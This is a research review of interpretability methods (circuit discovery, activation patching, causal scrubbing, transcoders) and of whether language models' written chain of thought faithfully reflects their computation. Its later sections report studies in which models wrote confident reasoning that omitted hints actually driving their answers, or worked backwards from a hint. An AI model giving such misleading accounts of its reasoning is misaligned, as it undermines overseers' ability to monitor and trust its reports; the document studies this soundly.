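The experiment clearly shows that quite different parts of GPT-2 can do the task, but it is less clear that the model normally uses them as separate mechanisms. The program could choose from more than 32,000 connections, and GPT-2 does not normally run with 96 per cent of them set to zero. Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights raised a similar doubt. Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, slightly below chance, when they removed either circuit and kept everything else, including nearly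 all of the other circuit. If the two were independent, the other should have kept working, unless the 96 shared connections are essential.

Yavuz offers smaller-scale evidence from two-step questions, such as those that go from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with activations from the first step usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 in three small language models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident of its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more confident after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

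### Two analysts and one model

The existence of many circuits would matter little in practice if competent researchers usually found similar ones. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured whether they do, with regulation in mind. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. Mahale argues that if a provider files a circuit as evidence, a second analyst with the same model and software should reach a compatible conclusion.

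Mahale studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, varying the discovery method, the ablation, the altered sentences used for comparison, the performance measure, the rule for setting the circuit's size, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required standard, so 7,561 produced a result.

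A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. The statement gave the part of the model where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there were nine possible statements. The most common was "early layers, distributed", at 41.1 per cent of the results, followed by "late layers, sparse", at 28.5 per cent. These two can't both be right about where the model does the task. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

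Mahale then calculated how often two settings would lead to different statements, and whether agreeing on some of the choices would help:

| What the analysts agree on | Pairs of settings with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

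No single setting removes most of the disagreement, so a regulator could not solve the problem by standardising just one. But the table also shows that much of the 73.2 per cent comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, so it is not surprising that a program calls the smallest sparse and the largest distributed. The last row is a better measure of disagreement about where the model does the task, but it is an average that includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which made up over a third of the total and all produced the same statement. Among circuits of any one smaller size, different settings led to different statements in 34 to 58 per cent of pairs.

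At equal size, two settings gave different statements in 27 per cent of pairs for the discovered circuits, compared with 42 per cent for circuits made of randomly chosen connections, which shows that the discovered circuits were not arbitrary. Without the adjustment for size, the random circuits looked more stable than the discovered ones. Mahale reported this unadjusted result but warned against relying on it, because a large random circuit touches every component of the model and so can produce only one statement.

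### Different circuits, same computation?

The disagreement would be less serious if all these circuits did the same thing in slightly different ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, as in A B C D … A B C, where the answer is D. They used ACDC, a discovery method that goes through connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Running it on different kinds of sequences, such as ones made of rare or common words, produced 75 circuits.

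The circuits differed between kinds of words, but they also varied between runs on the same kind. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections recurred in all three runs on the same kind of words. Yet a circuit from one run worked about as well on another run's data as on its own. Connections that ACDC had found for only one kind of word helped with the other kinds 81 to 97 per cent as much as with their own. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer either by copying or from memory, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used separate components for the two methods. In those six models, the connections specific to one method did not help with the other.

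This is strong evidence that two circuits can differ in structure without representing different mechanisms. It also suggests keeping only the connections that recur across conditions. In all but the smallest model, connections that ACDC found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. *CIRCUS* (2026) similarly keeps the connections that recur across many analysis settings, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the examples change slightly.

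Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* behave differently from one another. Two of them got about the same number of sentences right, but they were both right or both wrong on only about 60 per cent of sentences. Some of that agreement is due to chance. For example, two unrelated circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on 82 per cent of sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The two circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

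That shows the circuits are not interchangeable, but partly because many of them barely do the task. Accuracy ranged from 51 per cent for the smallest circuits, hardly better than chance, to 95 per cent for the largest. A third of the circuits had only ten connections. Two circuits that perform close to chance will not agree, whatever mechanism the model uses. By contrast, nearly all of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy.

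For Mahale's largest circuits, raw agreement reached 92 per cent, within the 78 to 93 per cent that Bayat Makou and colleagues reported for theirs. Kappa was still below 0.05, but when circuits are nearly always right, kappa depends on whether they make the same few mistakes. Mahale also did not test whether the parts of one circuit improve another, which was the other side's main evidence. The objection therefore remains unresolved for circuits that do the task well.

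The discovery methods may be partly to blame. Mahale used methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that one such method recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy in most of their models, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99 per cent with circuits of the same size. A regulator could reasonably exclude circuits that perform so badly. But a competent analyst might choose these published methods, and Mahale was measuring what happens when analysts are free to choose. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a circuit as a product of the estimation procedure as well as the model.

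### When is a circuit fit to file?

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, had called for auditing standards after two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. Mahale adds a numerical rule. The provider lists all the settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs the analysis with each and counts how often each statement results. The provider may file the most common statement at tolerance α only if its share of the results, π*, is at least 1 − α. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, at least 80 per cent of the results must agree. For the indirect-object circuit, the most common statement had a share of 41.1 per cent. Even for the vaguest explanation for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, the share was only 72.9 per cent.

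The rule spares a regulator from deciding which settings are correct. But somebody has to decide which are defensible, and a provider could raise the score by listing only settings that agree.

The results come from one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared, and larger models could be more or less stable. The settings also came from a single software library, so they leave out some methods that other researchers use. The wording that Mahale quotes from the AI Act does not require a provider to file a circuit, and a provider might describe a system's general logic in other ways.

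More fundamentally, the rule measures agreement rather than faithfulness. In Mahale's own data, random circuits with 1,000 or more connections always produced the same statement, so they would pass at any tolerance even though they contain no information about how GPT-2 finds the name. A provider would also have to show that the statement differs from the one a random circuit would give.

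## Whether changing a model's internals proves a mechanism

A probe can read information from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a small network built so that the information a probe finds has no effect on the output. They argued for a stricter standard, under which an explanation must correctly predict how the output changes when a researcher alters the parts of the network it describes. Research on circuits relies on versions of this standard, and researchers now disagree about how much a correct prediction proves.

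### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the standard with a network that adds three digits. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits at one location, L1, copies the third to another, L2, and then adds the two values. If that is right, this algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that each step corresponds to a place in the network, and changing the step has the same effect as changing the activations there.

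To test the hypothesis, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the activation at L1, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 but overwrites L1 with the recorded activation. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If L1 held only the first digit, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if L1 had no effect, the output would still be 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention, which is another name for patching.

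One swap doesn't prove that L1 adds the first two digits. If L1 added the second and third digits instead, the network would also output 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Taking the activation from 4, 5 and 9 would distinguish the two hypotheses, since the first still predicts (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 and the second predicts 1 + (5 + 9) = 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. There are 1,000 possible inputs, so testing L1 alone takes a million swaps. In larger networks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the percentage that gave the predicted output.

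Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A model based on BERT got 88 per cent right, and its activations partly matched the steps of a logical algorithm for the task. A simpler model got 46 per cent right and showed no such match. A partial match is still informative if an explanation is only an approximation, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe the algorithms they look for as "faithful simplifications" in *Causal Abstraction* (2025).

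### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) turns a hypothesis into a list of activation swaps that should leave the model's performance unchanged. In the addition network, L1 should affect the output only through the sum of the first two digits. So when the input is 1, 2 and 3, a researcher can take the L1 activation from a run on 3, 0 and 8, and the L2 activation from a run on 7, 7 and 3. The output should still be 6.

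The method then works backwards, doing the same at every earlier step. It builds the activation for 3, 0 and 8 from several runs, with one supplying the 3, another the 0, and a random one everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Making all the permitted swaps at once is a stricter test than making them one at a time, especially of claims that something doesn't matter. But causal scrubbing checks only that performance stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention checks for a specific change in the output.

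Chan and colleagues tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that classified strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They set the normal model's performance at 100 per cent and the result with shuffled labels at 0. Their hypothesis identified three important attention heads and what each one checks. When they added an account of how two of the heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the performance. With an account of the third head instead, it recovered 84 per cent, and with both accounts, 72 per cent. The version with both accounts combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

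They also tested the simple textbook account of the induction mechanism described earlier. On web text where induction is likely to help, this account explained the heads' behaviour poorly, recovering only 35 per cent of a two-layer model's performance. The figure rose to 86 per cent after they added several details to the account, such as letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

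It is hard to say how good a causal scrubbing score has to be. A member of the team later wrote of the lower scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A high score can also be misleading, because causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also favour a hypothesis that omits components that suppress the behaviour, such as the negative name-mover heads in GPT-2.

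Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, concluded in a later review that the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Few others had adopted the method, and Shlegeris suspected this was partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of toy models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

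### Patching through a dormant pathway

A network may represent a piece of information with a combination of many neurons, which researchers describe as a direction in the space of activations. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which uses training to find a direction along which patching has the predicted effect. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that the search can find a direction that plays no part in the model's normal operation.

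Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the network copies x. The first value is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if somebody changed it. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose that x is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run where x is 5. Patching the third value changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. The researcher could instead patch along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The two runs differ by 4 in the first value and by 0 in the second, so the patch splits the difference and adds 2 to each. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both patches produce the same output, but the second uses variation in the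 disconnected value to switch on the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. They searched the MLP at layer 8 and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, for a direction encoding whether the repeated name, "John", came first or second in the sentence. The original study had found no significant contribution to the task from the layer 8 MLP. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the preference usually reversed.

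| What they patched | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is whatever the layer's output weights map to zero. No direction in the residual stream is completely disconnected, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name-mover heads don't read.

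In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, as in the toy network. When the researchers replaced all of the layer's activations with those from the other sentence, the model's preference for the right name rose slightly. They also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is not evidence that the layer has learned anything about names.

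They found similar directions in a larger GPT-2 model, where a patch could change its output for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. They also showed that these patches are closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one layer. This may explain why earlier researchers were able to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended distributed alignment search, a method several of them had developed. They obtained much the same results in GPT-2 as Makelov et al., so the two groups disagree about what the results mean.

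Wu and colleagues argued that even a good direction can have a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so removing that part is an unfair test. Their example was a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful, the third value in the toy network. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculated that patching along this new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

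That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch by a vector of length 1, and if the remaining part is rescaled to that length, the output is exactly 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their result, but rescaling removes it. However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values. In this network both directions pass the test with rescaling and fail without it, so the toy example supports neither side. The GPT-2 results are better evidence because the test clearly separated the two directions there.

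Researchers also disagreed about whether the effect was large enough to matter. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which Wu and colleagues took as a failure to find anything. They argued that a large percentage reduction in preference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with effects of this size would together reliably change the answer. They have a point, because GPT-2 starts out favouring the right name by about 33 to 1. On a typical sentence, a reduction of 46.7 per cent would still leave the right name favoured by between 6 and 7 to 1.

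Wu and colleagues' criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Each direction may therefore mean only "give the other prompt's answer", and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. In the experiment on names, by contrast, Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

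The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of the model's mechanism. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that changes the output when patched as a real fact about the network, which a good method should be able to discover. Makelov and colleagues argue that the patch creates a pathway that does nothing in normal operation. They admit that the true mechanism has no settled definition. They also allow that the MLP might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out, which the patch would separate. They consider this unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in every MLP layer between two components that pass along information about the names, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the mechanism.

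The toy network can't settle this question either. Its hidden values always have the form (x, 0, x), so (1, 0, 5) is as abnormal as (3, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a change of coordinates would make the suspicious direction look like the faithful one. For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues have the stronger argument if faithfulness concerns the process that normally produces the output. Replacing all of the layer's activations with those from the other sentence did not weaken the preference, so even if there are two cancelling signals, the layer's overall contribution is close to zero. Wu and colleagues' view makes more sense for someone who wants to control the model. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the absence of dormant pathways among the assumptions that researchers should state when they use patching.

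### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Distributed alignment search uses a linear map that rotates the activations so that each step of the algorithm has its own coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and there is evidence that networks represent some information non-linearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it.

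Roughly, the map can perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. If every input produces a unique activation, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input and calculate the value of each step in the algorithm. After a swap, it can calculate the algorithm's answer and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. In the addition network, such a map could find the sum of the last two digits at L1 as easily as the sum of the first two.

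Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and an algorithm that checks whether the two names in a sentence follow the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. With a non-linear map, 100 per cent of the swaps gave the predicted output on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage, including before training.

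When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that had not appeared in its training data, its accuracy was low. This suggests that the map had learned about particular names rather than found a general mechanism. Testing on new sentences with names from the training data had not revealed the problem, so it matters how the test data differ from the training data.

Another answer is to allow only linear maps. On the largest model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. But this restriction assumes that the information is linear, and researchers want to find out whether it is. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

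A researcher could instead report how complex a map has to be. Simpler maps became sufficient over the course of training, as one would expect if the model was gradually learning the algorithm. But researchers have not agreed on how to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and their earlier debate about the same trade-off for probes did not settle it.

In practice, the maps could not match every algorithm. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, an algorithm that began by copying the first input scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small. The results are a strong reason not to accept high accuracy from a powerful map as proof of a mechanism. They matter much less for a direct swap, such as the one at L1, where the researcher overwrites the whole activation and trains no map. But Méloux and colleagues' finding that many explanations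 can fit one small network also applies to direct swaps.

### Substitute components

Some researchers replace parts of a model with more readable substitutes and then study the substitutes. Anthropic (2025) described its approach as identifying features, the interpretable building blocks of a model's calculations, and then describing the circuits through which they interact. This is difficult in MLPs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. It is trained to predict the layer's output from its input, with only a few of its units active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reported that transcoders were at least as faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

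Chris Olah of Anthropic came to think that researchers, himself included, had underestimated how big a change it was to move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain, whereas a transcoder describes how the model calculates them, and the transcoder could get the right outputs by a different method from the model's. Olah (2025) gives a simple example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, and tells readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

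The original model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two units for each number, one for positive values and one for negative: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly the same units. Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra unit, with no counterpart in the original model, that detected this list and produced the whole answer at once.

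The cause is the pressure to use few active units, because the original method needs three for the repeated list and the memorised answer needs only one. Olah found that the extra units depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of this pressure.

Both methods give the right answer for the repeated list, but they respond differently to small changes. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, only the first output changes in the original model. In the transcoder, the memorising unit responds to all three numbers together, so the change affects all three outputs. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two networks' Jacobians, which are tables of how strongly each output responds to each input. This removed the memorising unit, though some other units still differed slightly from the originals. A transcoder could also learn to match the Jacobian with units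 that are barely active, and Olah doubted that a perfect match was desirable in real models.

Olah noted one reason for optimism, which is that each transcoder replaces a single layer and has to reproduce that layer's output. This limits how far its method can diverge from the model's. Two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. But cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because their units can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model of logical operations with a known mechanism, and found that they could turn a calculation with several successive steps into a sum of single steps. The resulting circuit matched the model's behaviour but left out the intermediate steps.

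Intervening on a substitute doesn't solve this problem by itself. If a researcher switches off the transcoder's memorising unit and the output changes as predicted, that confirms how the transcoder works. The researcher still has to make an equivalent change in the original model to test whether it works the same way.

### From an effect to a mechanism

A successful intervention shows that changing a particular activation can change the output in the predicted way, at least on the inputs tested. Researchers need other evidence to show that the model normally works that way. Makelov and colleagues, for example, found a direction in the residual stream by training, and also calculated which direction would most strongly shift the name-mover heads' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also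 found that the S-inhibition heads write to the trained direction, as expected from the earlier account of the circuit. A dormant pathway would be unlikely to pass all these checks.

A failed prediction can be more decisive than a successful one. If the swap in the addition network gave 9 instead of the predicted 12, L1 would not hold the sum of the first two digits, even if a probe could read that sum there accurately. But finding no effect is weaker evidence, because another component may take over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

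Shlegeris thinks that fully faithful explanations of realistic models are unattainable, and that researchers should judge methods by practical results, such as whether they help detect a model that tampers with measurements. That is a sensible way to choose a tool, but it leaves open whether an explanation is faithful, because an explanation can improve people's decisions and still be false, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the misleading heat maps showed.

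## Written reasoning as an account of the model's reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers supplies an explanation in plain English, so nobody has to compute a heat map or search for a circuit. The explanation is also easy to believe. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that the third side is √(5² + 12²) = 13, adds the three sides and answers 30.

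Unlike a heat map, a language model's written reasoning may be part of the calculation. The model produces its output one word or word piece at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next piece. Suppose it is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 13, then adds the sides to get 30. It may have used the 13 it wrote, or it may have recalled 30 from a similar problem and written steps that merely look right. Since 2023, researchers have disputed how to tell these cases apart, and whether reasoning that does contribute to the answer can still leave out something important.

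### Adding a hint to the question

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that position for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning, and when it led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

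*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and wrote that a footballer as skilful as Silva could certainly take a throw-in. When option B was "implausible", it chose B again and wrote that goalkeepers and defenders usually take throw-ins, not midfielders. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect that the order of the options mattered.

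Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length. They put a hint that gave an answer into the prompt and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. In tests of this kind, the hint may be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or a line of metadata that contains the answer. Researchers count the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, because the hint must have influenced the model in those cases. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

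These rates vary between studies. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3, which had less training in reasoning, only 7 per cent. The rates also leave out most of the data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, and many failed to mention the hint in those cases too. These omissions are harder to interpret, since a hint that didn't change the answer may have had no influence worth reporting.

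Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem along with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to choose an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce that answer. They also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Internally, it had partly relied on something more like a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60.

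### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same and changed the reasoning. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences per sample.

In one test, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the answer was already the same as the one it gave after the full text, the remaining sentences had not affected it. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30 per cent own at least one and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The right answer is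 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2 per cent. With 24 changed to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, so it had clearly used the corrupted sentence. Because 6 per cent was not among the options, the model chose 4.67 per cent, which Lanham and colleagues describe as the closest option, though 7.2 is slightly closer.

The results depended heavily on the task. On algebra problems like this one, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. The model answered 96 per cent of the easiest science questions correctly without any reasoning, so the reasoning was rarely necessary there. But answers could depend on the reasoning even when it barely improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on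 it more than they did in any other task except algebra.

Two further tests checked whether the text helps for reasons a reader wouldn't notice. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not simply benefiting from extra time to compute. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the model was probably not relying on a code hidden in the choice of words. The dots result may not hold for every model. Barez and colleagues cite later work by Pfau and colleagues, who trained models to use meaningless filler to solve problems that the models could not solve without it.

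Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, written reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. That goes further than the evidence, because the larger model could often answer without writing anything down, which makes the text unnecessary but not false. A person who knows at once that 7 × 8 is 56 can still correctly explain how they know. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled may be faithful, and that they had no independent record of the model's reasoning to check their tests against.

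Researchers still corrupt reasoning steps to test faithfulness. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines this method with measurements of the model's internal states and uses only questions the model answers correctly.

### Mentioning an influence and needing the text

The hint tests require the reasoning to mention whatever influenced the answer, while Lanham and colleagues' tests require the answer to depend on the reasoning. Reasoning can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose the triangle problem came with a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copied 32 into its last step and gave it as the answer. The reasoning fails the hint test because it doesn't mention the hint. It may still pass the corruption test, because changing the last step could well change the answer.

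Barez and colleagues, who use this example, want reasoning to meet both standards. They set four criteria for a faithful chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer really results from the reasoning and not from some undisclosed motive.
- Completeness: the text includes every critical influence, though not every internal calculation.
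- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or law.

The last criterion, soundness, doesn't belong on the list, because text that shows a model's bad reasoning is still faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had already insisted that explanations should cover a model's mistakes. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary.

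They expect models to keep failing the completeness criterion because transformers process information in many components at once, and several routes may lead to the same answer. To find 24 ÷ 3, a model might recall the fact, recognise the multiplication table for 8 and calculate the result, all at the same time. A sequence of sentences can describe at most some of this. This is a reason to expect omissions, but by their definition an omission only matters if it concerns a critical influence.

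To measure how many researchers rely on written reasoning, Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, the main method or a safety argument would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers and 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems. These figures are rough, since the original version, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 such papers instead of 217 and put the share for autonomous systems at 17 out of 27. By either count, a substantial minority of researchers treat the text as an account of the model's internal process.

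They conclude, more mildly than their title suggests, that people should keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring but should not offer it as an explanation without further tests.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, doubt that the existing tests measure faithfulness. The tests change some text and compare the outputs, without examining what happens inside the model. A model could give consistent answers and explanations while producing them through separate internal processes. They therefore regard the tests as measures of self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

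They ran the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives some of their results for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each figure is the percentage of examples in which the test rated the reasoning as faithful.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 53 | 27 | 0 |
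| Replacing it with dots | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing it | 47 | 71 | 100 |

GPT-2 gets perfect scores on two tests and zero on the others because its answer hardly ever changes, whatever the researchers do to the text. An unchanged answer counts as a pass when they add a hint or paraphrase, and as a failure when they cut or corrupt the reasoning. The 11 models were also bad at the task. With written reasoning, none got more than 42 per cent right, where guessing would give 33. It is hard to say what a faithful account of near-random answers would look like, so the tests might disagree less for models that can do the task.

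Parcalabescu and Frank proposed their own measure, CC-SHAP. It calculates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. A score of 1 means the words contribute in the same proportions to both. They claim only that this brings them closer to the model's inner workings, and they classify CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency.

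Their objection is strongest for explanations that a model writes after answering, since such text can't have influenced the answer. It is weaker for reasoning written beforehand, which is a step between the question and the answer, so corrupting it resembles patching an activation. If the answer changes in the way the corrupted text implies, as it nearly did in the television example, the researcher has learned something about how the model reached its answer. The usual doubts about interventions still apply, including that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write.

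### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, answered the first version of Barez and colleagues' paper by arguing that hint tests don't distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness. A short text can't mention every influence on an answer, and a text that leaves one out may still describe the others correctly.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80 per cent of the time. They then ran other tests on the reasoning that had left out the hint. Replacing this reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent. They also trained the models to forget single reasoning steps and checked whether the answer changed.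 For one model, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

These results confirm that a text can meet one standard and fail the other, but that doesn't excuse the omission. A doctor might recommend a drug because the manufacturer paid for a holiday, but give the patient only medical reasons. Even if those reasons played a part, the patient would still want to know about the holiday.

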